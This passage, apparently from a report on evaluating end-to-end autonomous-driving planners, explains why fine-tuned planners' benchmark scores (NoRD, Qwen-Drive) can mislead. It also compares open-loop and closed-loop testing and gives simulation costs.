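NoRD's progress score was 0.817 × 0.846 = 0.69 before fine-tuning and 0.923 × 0.847 = 0.78 after. The plans that passed made no more progress than before, and the average planned speed fell. The score rose because the planner had become safer, but a reader could easily mistake the increase for faster driving. In Qwen-Drive, both factors rose.

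The remaining check is to test the planner in a different simulator and let it replan as it drives. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as an open-loop test because the planner plans once and gets no feedback. Better open-loop results may still predict better driving within one family of planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by Waymo in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures were regularly related as data and computing power grew, but not across different designs. Fine-tuning on a score can disrupt this relationship even when the design stays the same, as the ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive reversals show.

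Developers have to run both the old and the new planner in the changed simulator. Switching from playback to the controller lowered the imitation-trained Qwen-Drive's score by 0.089 and raised the fine-tuned version's by 0.435. Testing only the fine-tuned version would have shown that it scores higher with the controller, but not that fine-tuning improved the score with the controller and reduced it with playback.

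Such a test need not take much computing time. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, a simulated drive took 17 seconds of computing when a generative model produced new camera images, and 0.9 seconds when the planner received recorded images and only the car's own motion changed. The faster method works for drives of a few seconds, while the car is still close to where the recorded camera was.
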